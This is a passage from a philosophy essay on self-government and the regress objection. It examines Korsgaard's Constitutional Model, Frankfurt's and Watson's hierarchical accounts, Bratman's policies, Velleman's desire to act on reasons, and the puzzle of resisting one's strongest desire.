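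This concession bears on step 2 of the regress objection, the claim that a governing motive must be strong enough to prevail. Korsgaard leaves open whether that is true as a matter of cause and effect. She claims that people cannot decide anything by treating their own decisions as the result of a contest they are watching.

Korsgaard argues, against what she calls particularistic willing, that deciding also requires a principle. Ruth would will in this way if her reason to smoke this cigarette had no implications for any other case. Korsgaard argues that to see herself as the cause of what she does, Ruth must identify with the principle on which she chooses. Otherwise the principle is a third force that happened to reinforce one desire. But if her reason applies only to this case, she has nothing to identify with except the attraction that is moving her at the moment. Nothing then separates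 her from the series of attractions that move her, so no one is the author of the act.

The principle need not be simple or final. Someone can become a doctor because she wants to, even though society would collapse if everyone did the same. This shows only that her reason depends on society's need for doctors, and she can add that condition to her maxim. Korsgaard calls a principle provisionally universal if the person treats it as holding in every case of its kind but is ready to revise it when she meets an exception.

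### Five constitutions of the soul

So far the argument seems to imply, implausibly, that nobody can act unjustly, because only a unified person can act and injustice destroys unity. Korsgaard replies by comparing actions to houses. A house is a habitable shelter, so a leaking roof makes it bad as a house. Its builder was still building a house, but did it badly. Bad actions are defective in the same way, because they come from a constitution that unifies the person poorly.

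One of Korsgaard's examples is Harriet, named after a character in Jane Austen's *Emma*. Harriet is free and mentally normal, but whenever she has to make an important decision, she asks Emma what to do and then does it. She governs herself, since nobody forces her to obey Emma, but she uses her self-government to hand control to Emma. Korsgaard thinks people who follow their desires without much reflection do something similar.

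Plato describes several ways for a soul to have the wrong ruler. In Books VIII and IX of the *Republic*, he names five constitutions and ranks them from best to worst. Korsgaard summarises four of them as principles of honour, prudence, wantonness and obsession.

In the aristocratic soul, reason rules for the good of the whole. A commander with such a soul surrenders if he sees that surrender is best for his city, however disgraceful it looks. The timocratic person loves honour and the outward beauty of goodness. He usually makes the right choice, but Korsgaard imagines him fighting for his city when it is time to surrender. He is so attached to the glamour of fighting that he may be unable to stop, even for the city's sake.

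The oligarchic person is thrifty and cautious, and holds down his unnecessary desires because they are unprofitable. Plato says he is in a way two people. An oligarchic Ruth might refuse cigarettes because they cost money, but this would stop working if someone gave her a free carton. According to Korsgaard, a strong enough temptation can make the oligarchic person literally lose control of himself.

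Plato's democratic person treats all his pleasures as equals and hands himself over to each in turn, as if choosing by lot. Korsgaard's example is Jeremy, a student who sits down to revise for an examination but feels restless and goes for a walk. He sees a book in a shop window and goes in to look for it, but before he finds it, a friend invites him for a beer. While he waits for the beer, the noise in the bar gives him a headache, so he goes home without drinking it, in too much pain to study. Not every democratic person has evenings like this, but Jeremy's desires will fit together only by accident, if they ever do.

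In the tyrannical soul, everything else serves a single desire, which Plato takes to be erotic. A man obsessed with a former lover might quit his job to watch her house. Korsgaard compares the tyrant to someone with a delusion, who can organise his whole life around it but loses touch with reality.

The tyrannical soul is the most awkward case for her because it seems unified. She says its problem differs from that of the three constitutions above it, whose unity depends on luck, but admits she has only sketched it. Rose-Barry (2017), in *Defective Actions and Tyrannical Souls*, objects that her theory cannot adequately account for evil. In her defence, Chappell (2010), in *Book Review. Self-Constitution*, points out that wicked people in real life are often less effective than villains in fiction. Hitler, for example, got up at ten, ranted at his generals and slept through the afternoon.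 But Chappell concedes that this describes Hitler's later years and that he may have been more effective in the 1930s. Even if the wicked are usually ineffective, it does not follow that disunity makes them wicked.

### The paradox of self-constitution

Korsgaard holds that people make themselves into agents by acting. She calls the resulting problem the paradox of self-constitution. It seems that a person must exist before she can act, and so cannot make herself by acting.

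Korsgaard answers by comparing agents with other living things. Chappell reports that she thinks a giraffe's function is simply to keep living as a giraffe and to have young. A giraffe eats leaves, and the leaves maintain the body that lets it eat more leaves. It never stood outside itself and put itself together. Self-constitution is likewise what she calls an endless activity, as much a matter of maintaining a self as of creating one. When Ruth refuses a cigarette on principle, her refusal comes from her existing constitution and helps to maintain it.

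This removes the paradox for anyone who is already an agent, but Ruth was once a baby who acted on no principles. Chappell considers the objection that a person must have acted on principle for a first time, and that nothing could have prepared her for it. Chappell replies that such abilities develop gradually. A child may be unable to read on 1 June and able to read on 1 July without any particular day being the first on which she could.

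That is also a fair answer to part of Paul Edwards's argument, which assumed a first effort. If principled action develops by degrees, it may have no first exercise. But gradual development has causes too, and a child who learns to read over a month still has the skill partly because someone taught her. Korsgaard's answer shows how self-government can begin without a miracle, but it does not make the beginning the agent's own work. Strawson would say that his argument requires nothing more.

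### Can authority enforce its rulings?

Butler thought that conscience had authority but not the power to match it, and the same may be true of reason in the Constitutional Model. The authority to make a decision does not ensure that it is carried out, so Korsgaard treats execution as a separate step. She says that pleasure, pain and fear sometimes divert people from what they have decided to do.

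Plato gives the job to spirit. Leontius was furious with his own eyes when he could not stop himself from looking at the corpses, and Plato takes this anger to show that the soul has a third part. The anger can't belong to appetite, because it opposes an appetite, or to reason, because small children and animals have it too. In the city, the auxiliaries do the same job by holding on to what the rulers have taught them. Ruth's counterpart to the auxiliaries might be her pride in having gone a week without smoking, or the shame she would feel at starting again.

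Leontius is an odd example to use in support of the alliance between reason and spirit, because he gives in to appetite. Bobonich argues that Leontius's reason and spirit both opposed looking to the end, and that appetite overcame them. Plato's next task in the dialogue is to show that spirit and reason are different things. If Leontius's reason had wanted to look while his spirit was still disgusted, their disagreement would already have shown this, and Plato would not have needed the further example he gives.

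Training might prevent such defeats. Later in the *Republic* Plato compares desire to a stream, which has less left for other things if it flows strongly towards one. Some scholars conclude that reason is safe in a soul whose desires flow mostly in reason's direction. Bobonich replies that any particular action depends on the strength of the desires competing at the time. Someone may care more about honour than about food, drink and sex over his life as a whole, yet on a given evening want a drink more than some minor honour.

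Korsgaard herself describes a defeat of this kind, in which a person who lives justly and is committed to keeping a secret gives it away under torture. In Korsgaard's view, the commitment was genuine and applied even under torture, and the person failed to keep it. But Korsgaard also says that a truly just person never falls apart. The two claims are consistent if the person who gave away the secret was less than perfectly just. In that case, however, having an aristocratic soul depends partly on how much a person can withstand, and a theory of authority cannot explain where that strength comes from.

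The best reply on Korsgaard's behalf comes from Plato's account of moderation, which he defines, for a city, as agreement among all the classes about who should rule. A government that its citizens accept needs fewer police than an oligarchy that holds down an angry workforce. Reason that rules for the good of the whole, and satisfies the appetites when they are reasonable, may likewise meet less resistance than reason that only represses them. If so, self-control takes less strength when reason governs well. This seems right, but the desire Ruth has to resist is a craving for nicotine, which does not become more reasonable because she treats her other desires fairly.

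Upbringing raises a further difficulty for Korsgaard. The rulers of Plato's city educate the auxiliaries, but a small child has spirit before she has reason, so her own reason cannot have given spirit its first lessons. Like A's courage, the first strength on reason's side comes from outside. In a later paper on the virtues, Korsgaard argues that virtues as Aristotle understood them do not meet the requirement that an agent make herself into the particular agent she is, and that he therefore cannot explain moral responsibility. The same complaint could apply to a well-trained spirit.

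Korsgaard's discussion of Kant's politics suggests a reply. Suppose that a hundred people want to form a state. Ninety-eight want democracy, and two want to put a man called Solomon in charge. They cannot settle the matter by voting, because they disagree about whether the majority should rule. So there is usually no legitimate way to choose the first ruler. According to Korsgaard, Kant thought that this stops mattering once there is a constitution with separate offices, because the people then govern themselves through its procedures and no longer have to place sovereignty in anyone's hands. Similarly, Ruth's parents may have put reason in charge before she could agree to it, but she can still govern herself now if she makes her decisions through reason.

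This is a good answer to the demand that authority have a legitimate origin, but it doesn't explain where a ruler's power comes from. Korsgaard asks us to suppose that "somehow or other" there is a ruler under whom the people can act together. The constitution makes that ruler's power legitimate, but the ruler must already have the power.

### Moland's regress

Most versions of the regress objection move upwards, from a ruler to whatever rules the ruler. In *Commitments of a Divided Self*, Moland (2008) describes one that moves downwards, because the part that obeys also needs certain abilities. Her target is Korsgaard's earlier book *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), in which a reflective self stands back from a person's desires and chooses that person's commitments, such as being a teacher or a friend. Korsgaard quotes the phrase "I couldn't live with myself if I did that" and concludes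 that "there are two selves here". Moland calls the one that isn't the reflective self the committed self.

The reflective self supplies principles, and the committed self must order its desires by them. To do this, the committed self must understand the principles and want to live up to them, so it must be reflective too. But then it divides into its own reflective self and committed self. The inner committed self must also be able to follow principles, so it divides in the same way. Moland considers adding a third self that chooses between the other two, but this third self could not choose unless it too were reflective.

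Korsgaard could stop this regress by saying that the committed self does not reflect and is only a jumble of desires. Moland thinks this would make it impossible to understand how people change. A doctor might leave medicine because she dislikes managed health care and wants more time with her family. These reasons come from her particular life. If the reflective self is free because it stands apart from such particulars, it is unclear how it could make the decision.

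Moland notes that Korsgaard described the self in less divided terms in her 2002 lectures, and the Constitutional Model goes further in that direction. In that model, appetites make proposals but do not have to understand principles or aspire to anything. The person identifies with a constitution that includes her appetites, so she does not stand apart from her experience. Proposing, deciding and carrying out are stages in one person's action, as a petition, a vote and its enforcement are stages in one political decision. When Ruth decides not to smoke, no second Ruth receives the order and has to think about whether to comply.

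Plato's text makes this reply a little harder to give. On Bobonich's reading, the appetitive part can work out means to its ends and form an idea of its own good. He observes that ex-smokers know what it is like to devise elaborate ways of getting cigarettes while judging that it would be best not to smoke. If Ruth's appetite can make plans, it looks rather like a small agent, and we can ask what unifies it. Korsgaard would do better to say that Ruth makes the plans herself, under the influence of her craving. I think her later view, amended in this way, escapes Moland's regress, as long as carrying out a decision does not require a further decision to obey it. But when someone decides and then fails to act, the model's only explanation is that spirit did not carry out the decision.

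### Pendlebury on giving desires a hearing

Other critics object to Korsgaard's image of a person who feels a powerful impulse, steps back from it and asks whether she has a reason to act. If the impulse is a brute force unrelated to reason, they ask why it should count when she deliberates. They instead regard human desires as products of reason, something like judgments with feelings attached. Pendlebury (2025), in *The Kantian's Desire*, calls this view transformativism and argues that Kant did not need it.

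According to Kant, every finite rational being necessarily has her own happiness as an end. On Pendlebury's reading, happiness is the satisfaction of her inclinations as a system, so far as they can be satisfied together and over her whole life. It is a "big end with little ends in it", and the object of any inclination is a candidate for one of the little ends. An inclination that starts outside reason can therefore still matter when she deliberates, because satisfying her inclinations is already one of her aims. The moral law limits which little ends she may adopt. A good person keeps to that limit when she works out what her happiness consists in, while a bad person ignores it.

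This seems to describe Ruth's position well, without treating her craving for nicotine as a product of her reason. She considers the craving because she wants to be happy and smoking would please her, and she rejects it because smoking endangers too many of the other things she wants.

Pendlebury does not think it obvious that Korsgaard can use this account. Korsgaard holds that a person's ends have no normative standing unless some principle assigns them to that person, whereas Kant thinks that everyone has the end of happiness by nature. I think Korsgaard's best response is that the constitution gives desires their standing. In her reading of Plato, the appetites have the office of supplying what the person needs, and reason has to rule for the good of the whole. A ruler who refused to hear petitions would be failing at the job. Korsgaard also cites Kant's later view that natural inclinations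 are good in themselves and that trying to root them out would be harmful. On either account, a desire's claim to a hearing is independent of its strength, so neither explains what happens when reason rejects a strong desire and the desire persists.

### Garnett: is the democratic soul really disunified?

Jeremy had a bad evening, but Garnett (2011), in *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, doubts that he lacked unity. Jeremy had a principle, to act on whatever he most wanted at the time, and he followed it all evening. He also did not fail to take the means to his ends, because he gave up each end as soon as he wanted something else more.

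Jeremy isn't committed to anything in particular, such as passing the examination. But Garnett points out that the tyrant has more of that kind of commitment than anyone, and Plato ranks the tyrant below Jeremy. Garnett then tells the story again with better motives. This time Jeremy is in love with Neil, and the book is a rare edition he has long wanted to give his father. He weighs his projects carefully at every turn but still gets the same headache and goes home having achieved nothing, which could happen to a just person too.

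Garnett thinks Korsgaard conflates two kinds of unity. A person has procedural unity if she has some constitution, so that part of her can speak for the whole. The argument against particularistic willing shows at most that agents need procedural unity. Jeremy, the timocrat and the oligarch all have it. To rank constitutions, Korsgaard needs a second kind of unity that comes in degrees, and a separate argument that agency requires it. This second kind might just be a good quality for an agent to have, like being clever or agile. Garnett compares republican constitutions, which deliberately separate the powers of government. They are disunified in one sense, but nobody would call them defective for that reason.

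In reply, Korsgaard could say that the two Jeremys differ in how they would respond to trouble. The careful one cares about whether his projects fit together, so after an evening like this he can order the book in advance or study before he goes out. The democratic one has no principle that would lead him to do so. He depends on luck in a way that the careful one does not, even when their evenings are identical. I find this a convincing explanation of why democratic souls are worse at running their lives, but it does not show that they are less than full agents, which is what Garnett asked for.

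Korsgaard also argues that nobody can choose to be an oligarch or a democrat. In her view, both constitutions fall apart under certain conditions, so choosing either would commit a person only conditionally to their own unity. If those conditions arose and the person fell apart, nobody would be left to keep the commitment. Garnett answers that the oligarch can go on doing what is prudent whatever happens, and the democrat can go on doing what he wants. To show that the oligarch falls apart, Korsgaard has to appeal to temptations too strong for him, so her argument depends on force again.

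They also disagree about conflict over time. Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman, a socialist, who will inherit large estates and intends to give them to the peasants. He expects to become more conservative as he ages, so he signs a contract now that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he begs her. Korsgaard says that he is at war with himself, because he treats his future reasons as obstacles when he should be asking whether they are good ones. Chappell expresses her challenge by asking why the nobleman can't hold himself to the plan if his wife can.

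The same challenge applies to Ruth when she throws away her cigarettes in the morning to stop herself from smoking in the evening. In her case the obvious answer is that she may not be strong enough by then. Garnett argues that even a perfectly virtuous person could have good evidence that she was about to collapse morally, and might then have a duty to limit the damage in advance. Korsgaard can reply that such a person would see the collapse as a failure by her own standards, whereas the nobleman merely expects to have different values. Ruth differs from the nobleman in the same way, because she already thinks that smoking this evening would be a mistake. So someone can plan against her future self without lacking the kind of unity that Korsgaard cares about.

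Garnett's last objection returns to the authority regress. Korsgaard says that a person who sides with one of her desires can always step back and see it as one more force inside her. Garnett objects that she can step back from a principle in the same way, and then needs a higher principle to decide whether to keep the first. Korsgaard raised this worry herself in 2008 and answered that the regress stops at principles that are constitutive of deciding. A person needs no further reason to follow such a principle, because without it she would not be deciding at all.

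That is the kind of stopping point needed to end the authority regress, since it explains why the question no longer arises. Garnett allows that it may be right, but notes that Korsgaard cannot use it in the argument against particularistic willing, because that argument is supposed to prove that acting on principle is constitutive of action. He also doubts that an agent must identify with anything general. Harry Frankfurt describes a mother who concludes that she should give up her child for adoption but cannot bring herself to sign the papers when the time comes. She sides with her desire to keep this child, without any view about other mothers or other children, and Garnett sees no reason to deny that she acts.

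Korsgaard's best reply is that the mother can't question her desire without asking for a reason, and that a reason always applies to more than one case. If she keeps reflecting, she is committed to principles. But she might stop. Garnett thinks most people avoid endless reflection by breaking it off when they have to act. They then act on whatever they identify with and have not yet stepped back from, which could be a principle or a desire. Korsgaard's reply also leaves open which principle a person should follow. The oligarch who refuses a cigarette to save money is acting on principle just as much as someone who refuses it for the good of her whole life.

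## Hierarchical views: where a chain of higher-order desires can stop

Korsgaard ends the authority regress with principles that nobody can give up while still making decisions. Harry Frankfurt tried to explain self-government without such principles. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), he explained it by how a person's desires relate to one another, and in later papers he worked out where the series of higher-order desires could stop. Other philosophers proposed different stopping points. Each philosopher has to explain why Ruth's wish to quit smoking has an authority that her craving lacks.

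### Three addicts

Ruth's wish to be moved by her desire to quit is a second-order volition. A second-order desire is not a volition if the person wants to have a desire without wanting to act on it. In Frankfurt's example, a doctor who treats drug addicts wants to feel their craving so that he can understand them better, but he does not want it to lead him to take the drug.

Frankfurt then compares three addicts, all of whom take the drug. The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants the drug but also wants to refuse it, and he has a second-order volition to act on the desire to refuse. The wanton may have the same two desires, but he doesn't care which one he acts on. The willing addict is pleased with his craving and would try to revive it if it faded.

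In *Frankfurt's compatibilist theory of free will*, Speaks (2009) explains that Frankfurt modelled freedom of the will on freedom of action. Someone has freedom of action if she is free to do what she wants. She has freedom of the will if she is free to have the will she wants, where her will is whichever desire actually moves her. Speaks thinks one strength of the theory is that it relies on nothing more mysterious than desire.

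This is why acting on a desire one wants to be moved by counts as self-government. If Ruth refuses a cigarette because she wants to quit, and she wants that desire to move her, then she has sided with it. The unwilling addict has also taken a side, but he acts against it. Rostbøll (2004), in *Freedom as Satisfaction*, quotes Frankfurt's remark that such an addict can meaningfully call his craving "a force other than his own". The wanton could not meaningfully say this, because he has no view about which desire should move him.

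The willing addict is harder to classify. He has the will he wants, but his craving would have made him take the drug even if he had hated it. Frankfurt concludes that his will is not free, although he takes the drug freely and may be morally responsible for taking it. Scanlon explains that the addict lacks free will because it is only a coincidence that he acts on a desire he wants to act on.

Rostbøll finds two conceptions of freedom in these remarks. On the first, a person is free only if she could have made a different desire effective, so her second-order volitions need some power over what she does. On the second, she is free if the desire that moves her agrees with her second-order volition, whatever produced the agreement. Rostbøll argues that Frankfurt's original definition of free will required the power, and that Frankfurt seems to require only the agreement in later work.

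### Watson's objection

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asked whether someone could be a wanton about her own second-order volitions. Suppose the unwilling addict's wish to be moved by his desire to refuse came over him much as the craving did, and he does not care whether he has it. He then has two first-order desires and one second-order desire, and it is unclear why the second-order desire should represent him. In his introduction to the anthology *Free Will*, Watson (1982) more bluntly called higher-order desires "simply further desires", with no special authority unless the person identifies with them too.

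The order of a desire depends only on what the desire is about, so it does not show how much the desire matters to the person or whether she stands behind it. After watching old films, Ruth might sometimes wish she were a woman who followed her craving for cigarettes without a second thought. That wish is also a second-order volition, and it opposes her other one. Since both have the same order, their order cannot settle which is her real position.

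Frankfurt therefore has three options:

1. A second-order volition has authority simply because it is second-order. Ruth's two conflicting wishes make this very implausible.
2. It has authority because the person endorses it with a third-order desire. But the same question arises about the third-order desire, and then about the fourth.
3. It has authority because of something else. But then that other thing, and not the hierarchy, explains why some desires count as the person's own.

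The second option is the authority regress, which is vicious for the same reason as the chain of borrowed sugar. Watson favours the third option. Frankfurt wants to explain identification through higher-order desires, but Watson thinks the explanation appears to run the other way, and that higher-order desires matter only when the person already identifies with them. Frankfurt later conceded that being of a higher order is not enough to give a desire authority, and the later proposals are all attempts to say what else is needed.

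Watson also worried about where second-order volitions come from. The citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose rulers condition them from infancy, might have perfectly effective second-order volitions. Watson admitted that this objection applies equally to his own theory. It did not trouble Frankfurt, whose theory was never meant to answer the origin regress. He thought it conceivable that forces beyond people's control determine which of them have free wills.

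### Making up one's mind

Frankfurt first replied that a person can end the series by committing herself decisively to one of her first-order desires. According to a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, he held that this commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels. An unwilling addict who sides decisively with his desire to refuse the drug has in effect also settled whether he wants to side with it, and whether he wants to want that.

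Piper (1985), in *Two Conceptions of the Self*, asks what grounds the addict has for this decision. If he has none, the commitment is as arbitrary as stopping anywhere else. He might have stopped because he was tired of examining himself, but Piper points out that tiredness confers no authority, just as refusing to hear someone's objections does not settle who was right. If he does have grounds, Piper argues, they cannot be desires of any order, since someone could reopen the regress by asking why those desires should impress us.

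In "Identification and Wholeheartedness", Frankfurt tries to show that ending the chain of higher-order desires need not be arbitrary. He imagines someone who adds up some figures and checks the answer. She could keep checking, but at some point she accepts the result without reservation and expects every further accurate check to agree with it. Similarly, a commitment to a desire is decisive if the person believes that no further accurate inquiry would require her to change her mind.

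The comparison does distinguish between stopping from conviction and stopping from fatigue. But more checking is pointless once a sum is right because the sum has a correct answer whether or not anybody checks it. It is less clear what the addict could be right about when he inquires into his desires. If the question is whether the drug is good for him, then the drug's goodness or badness justifies ending the inquiry, and his commitment merely reflects it. If the question is only what he will go on wanting, then he is predicting that his higher-order desires will agree with each other, and Watson can ask why their agreement matters.

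Rostbøll credits a further problem to the philosopher Michael Bratman. People sometimes make decisions without identifying with them. The addict might feel, even as he decides to enter a clinic, that he is acting out his family's wishes. If a decision can be alien in this way, it also needs an endorsement, so the regress moves from desires to decisions.

The new requirement also changes how the view classifies some unwilling addicts. In 1971 it was enough that the addict wanted his desire to refuse the drug to win out over his craving, but now he must want this without reservation. An addict who hates his addiction but suspects that he would feel differently after more thought has not yet made the craving external to himself.

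### Having no interest in change

Frankfurt gave up the appeal to decisions. In "The Faintest Passion" he proposed that the person must be satisfied with the endorsing desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describe this satisfaction as an absence of restlessness or resistance, and Frankfurt says that it consists in having no interest in making changes. Because satisfaction is not a further attitude, it does not need a further desire to endorse it, so the regress does not start.

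Rostbøll replies that Frankfurt's appeal to satisfaction solves the regress problem by making the free person resemble the wanton. Frankfurt writes that a satisfied person may know that his condition could improve at no net cost and "simply does not care", and the wanton does not care either. Frankfurt answers that satisfaction must be reflective, so the person must have no wish to change because he has understood and evaluated how things are with him. Rostbøll doubts that anyone can do this without taking a stance on his own desires, which satisfaction was supposed to make unnecessary.

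I doubt the conflict is quite this sharp. Ruth could think about her concern for her health, see nothing wrong with it and leave it alone, without forming a further desire to be concerned. She would still have evaluated the desire. But then her evaluation seems to be what distinguishes her from a wanton, and satisfaction is just the result when she finds nothing wrong.

Resignation is a more serious difficulty. Suppose the unwilling addict tries to stop for fifteen years, then gradually loses interest in stopping and comes to be at ease with his craving. If he has stopped trying but still wishes he were free of the drug, Frankfurt can say that he is not satisfied. But if the wish has gone too, he now seems to be a willing addict, because the craving outlasted his opposition to it. It would be odd if he could become self-governing by losing the struggle so completely.

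To exclude such cases, Rostbøll borrows five conditions from the philosopher Richard Double. The person must know her own mind, be motivated to examine her desires critically, have the intelligence to do so and the power to control her mental states, and be a single agent to whom the other four conditions apply. We could then ask whether the resigned addict has deceived himself, or has adjusted his second-order volition to match a craving he could not resist. These questions are sensible, but the condition about power requires control over one's own mental states, which is what a reply to the regress objection has to explain.

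Frankfurt's later view also treats addicts with mixed feelings differently. Someone may hate his addiction yet treasure the friends and late nights that go with it, and his higher-order desires may be as divided as his first-order ones. Frankfurt says that such a person has no position with which he identifies. When he acts on the craving, it does not overrule him, because he has not settled on a side.

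### Watson's values

Watson's own proposal distinguishes wanting something from valuing it, and uses no higher-order desires. For example, a mother has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly wants to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet. Neither thinks the act would be even slightly good, and the urge counts for nothing in its favour, so other considerations have nothing to outweigh.

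Watson makes the same distinction for desires that last. One man chooses celibacy because he thinks it will give him the most fulfilling life, but admits he is giving up something worthwhile. Another believes that his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil and that he loses nothing by abstaining. Both men have sexual desires, but only the first places any value on satisfying them.

On Watson's view, "what I most want" can mean either the thing I desire most strongly or the thing I value most highly. He takes from Plato the idea that judging something good is itself a source of motivation, so that reason does more than calculate how to satisfy desires that come from elsewhere. An action is unfree when the agent's own motivation prevents him from getting what he most values, as when an unwilling addict's desire for a drug leads him to take it even though he thinks it best to refuse.

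Watson's appeal to values avoids the original regress because values are mostly about the world rather than about other desires. When Ruth judges that smoking is not worth the damage to her lungs, she does not need a second-order value in favour of that judgment. Watson describes a person's values as the principles and ends that she would, in a cool and honest moment, call definitive of a good and defensible life. Piper thinks that the regress returns anyway. She imagines someone whose favourite activity is howling at the moon and who calls that a good and defensible life. We can still ask why those values are authoritative, so Watson may have only replaced a regress of desires with a regress of values.

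This objection is partly right. A value can be mistaken, and calling it rational does not make it rational. But whether a value is correct is a separate question from whether it is the person's own. The moon-howler may have silly values and still be the one who holds them. Piper also claims that whichever source of motivation causes an action expresses the agent's self at that moment. This seems hasty to me, because it would imply that the unwilling addict's craving expresses who he is whenever he gives in, which removes the distinction between him and the willing addict.

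Even when their values are sound, people do not always side with what they judge best. Someone may think that spending every weekend climbing is a waste of a good career and still do it wholeheartedly. This raises a problem for Watson. Suppose the willing addict thinks that the drug is ruining his life and that a better life is open to him, but he loves being the kind of person who takes it. Frankfurt would say that he takes the drug freely, whereas on Watson's 1975 view, his own will prevents him from doing what he most values.

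*Desires and Beliefs* (2014) raises a different objection to hierarchical views, which seems to apply to Watson as well. It distinguishes the desires that are a person's own from those that should be. An alcoholic may sincerely want her desire to drink to have no effect, even though it remains central to who she is. Disapproving of something in oneself is not enough to disown it. If so, the unwilling addict may be right that he should not act on his craving but wrong to call it an alien force.

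### Bratman's policies

Bratman explains why some attitudes have authority by appealing to the way a person's commitments extend over time. A policy, in his sense, is a general intention, such as Ruth's intention to turn down cigarettes at parties. Policies resemble the fixed purposes that Reid thought central to self-government. A self-governing policy is a policy about which desires to treat as giving one reasons when deciding what to do. Ruth would have one if she intended, from now on, to give her craving no weight.

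Such a policy has authority because it connects what she decided last month with what she does tonight and what she expects to do next year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) explains that plans help to make an agent more than a collection or sequence of mental states. A passing second-order wish does not do this. Bratman also requires that the person be satisfied with the policy, but he defines satisfaction more narrowly than Frankfurt does, as roughly the absence of conflict with her other self-governing policies.

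Stopping at policies is better than stopping at an unexplained decision, because the continuity policies provide is a reason to treat them differently from other attitudes. But an addiction also organizes a life. The addict plans his week around his supplier, keeps money aside and chooses his friends accordingly, and he may have done so for longer than anything else. Bratman can answer that the craving produces this order even though the addict never intended to give the craving that weight. The distinction is reasonable, but it relies on intentions having a special standing in addition to the continuity they provide. A policy can also persist out of habit after the person no longer understands why she adopted it.

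On a policy theory, the unwilling addict's case depends on his history. If he has spent years refusing to count the craving as a reason, then it opposes a settled policy. If he woke up this morning disgusted with himself and wanting to quit, he has a second-order volition and probably values quitting, but he has no policy yet. Frankfurt in 1971 and Watson would both say that the craving defeats him tonight. On a theory that relied on policies alone, he would not yet have a standpoint for the craving to defeat.

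### Velleman's desire to act on reasons

The philosopher David Velleman looked for a motive that a person could not step back from. In "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992), he agreed with Frankfurt that agents must take part in their own actions, and that a mere conflict among their desires does not involve them in this way. He proposed that the desire to act in accordance with reasons plays the agent's role. This desire leads a person to compare her motives as reasons for acting, then adds its own force to the motive that seems to provide the best reasons.

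The regress stops here because a person can't question this desire without acting on it. If Ruth wonders whether she should care so much about having reasons, she is already looking for reasons for and against caring. She could lose the desire, but she could not reason her way to rejecting it without relying on it. Velleman's stopping point is therefore close to Korsgaard's, except that he relies on a motive and she relies on a principle.

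One might object that a desire does not gain authority just because we cannot escape it. Velleman can reply that this desire does what we expect an agent to do, which is to consider various motives and back one of them, and that the agent's taking part can mean nothing more than this. Asking for a further self who owns the desire is like asking for the horse inside Hobart's locomotive. I find this fairly persuasive as an answer to the authority regress. However, it does little to settle which considerations are good reasons, so the oligarch who refuses a cigarette to save money can meet Velleman's conditions as well as anyone else.

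In the ordinary case, Velleman agrees with Watson about the unwilling addict. The addict sees better reasons to refuse the drug, and his craving moves him without the support of his desire to act on reasons. But Watson points out that an unsatisfied desire can cause suffering and so give someone a reason to get rid of it, either by satisfying it or by other means, such as tranquillisers. An addict in severe withdrawal who cannot reach a doctor might conclude that one dose is the least bad option. His desire to act on reasons would then favour taking the drug, and on Velleman's view he would be fully involved in taking it. He might still hate the craving and wish it had no influence on him, and he would be breaking his policy of giving it no weight.

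Velleman also connects agency with self-understanding. Hinchman (2010), in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*, discusses Velleman's argument that an agent has a reason to avoid plans he cannot make stable sense of. Velleman's example is someone who promises to cooperate while intending to cheat. If the cheat tries to see his plan through his partner's eyes, he must imagine the partner detecting it, which would make it pointless. Hinchman accepts that people can't govern themselves without understanding what they are doing, but he replies that the cheat's plan would make perfect sense to an accomplice. The addict's conduct can make sense too. After fifteen years, he and his friends may find another relapse easier to understand than a refusal, but that hardly shows that he governs the relapse.

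### Authority without power

Suppose, finally, that the unwilling addict passes every test. He has committed himself without reservation to refusing the drug, and he has no interest in changing his mind. He thinks the drug is worthless, has for years had a policy of ignoring his craving, and sees no good reason to make an exception tonight. He takes the drug anyway, even though all the proposals agree that his desire to refuse it is his own position.

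The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares people in this condition to a political leader who has official status but no real power to make decisions. Butler had made a similar point about conscience. The addict cannot improve his position merely by endorsing his refusal more often or at a higher level. If his second-order volition is too weak to stop him, wanting to have that volition will help only if this further desire adds some strength of its own.

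Watson's distinction explains how the addict can fail to do what he most values, but not what would make his values and desires match. Watson says in a footnote that the distinction does not separate ordinary weakness of will from compulsion, and that doing so would take a careful study of what people mean by the strength of a desire. He also compares deliberately cultivating an appetite to jumping from an aeroplane, where a person may choose to jump but what follows no longer depends on that choice.

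Frankfurt's 1971 definition comes closer to the problem because it requires that a person with free will be able to make a different desire effective. The unwilling addict lacks this ability, so the definition correctly implies that his will is not free. But it does not explain how anyone else comes to have the ability. On Velleman's account, the desire to act on reasons adds its force to the addict's wish to refuse. How much it adds depends on the addict, and the craving may still be stronger than both desires together. He could refuse only if the desires that favor refusing outweighed the craving, or if something besides the relative strength of his desires affected what he did.

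## How someone can resist what they want most

Owen has decided to eat less sugar. He thinks he should leave the cookie in front of him alone, but he wants to eat it more than he wants to do anything else. As with the addict who sides with refusing the drug, it is clear which desire is Owen's own, but the other one is stronger. Most people would say that Owen can still resist the cookie, but philosophers have found it hard to explain how.

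### Three claims that cannot all be true

Each of these claims is plausible by itself:

1. People do what they most want to do (the Law of Desire).
2. Resisting a desire is something they do on purpose.
3. They can resist their strongest desire at the time they have it.

Suppose Owen resists the cookie while most wanting to eat it. By claim 2, he resists on purpose. By claim 1, he must then most want to resist. But he cannot most want to resist and most want to eat at the same time, so at least one of the claims must be false. This is the puzzle of synchronic self-control. Diachronic self-control does not raise it, because at breakfast Owen can most want to hide the cookies, and at four o'clock he can most want to eat them.

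The simplest reply is that anyone who resists must have wanted most to resist, which gives up claim 3. In *Deliberative Agency, Self-Control, and the Divided Mind*, Altehenger mentions Neil Sinhababu as a philosopher who rejects the usual description of what a tempted person most wants. Sripada thinks that Owen would then have no special need for willpower, since his strongest desire would already keep him from the cookie. This is a little hasty because, as Hobart pointed out, a desire can feel very strong and still have less tendency to prevail, so refusing it might take effort even when refusing is what Owen most wants. But the reply does not help someone whose craving really is the stronger desire.

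Psychologists have the same problem. *The Willpower Paradox*, a paper in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, identifies three common assumptions about self-control that cannot all hold: people recruit self-control intentionally, human beings are unitary agents, and self-control consists in overriding the currently strongest desire. According to the paper, any coherent theory must abandon one of them. Two of these assumptions match claims 2 and 3. The assumption that people are unitary plays the same role as claim 1, because only a single agent with a single ranking of desires must follow whichever desire ranks highest.

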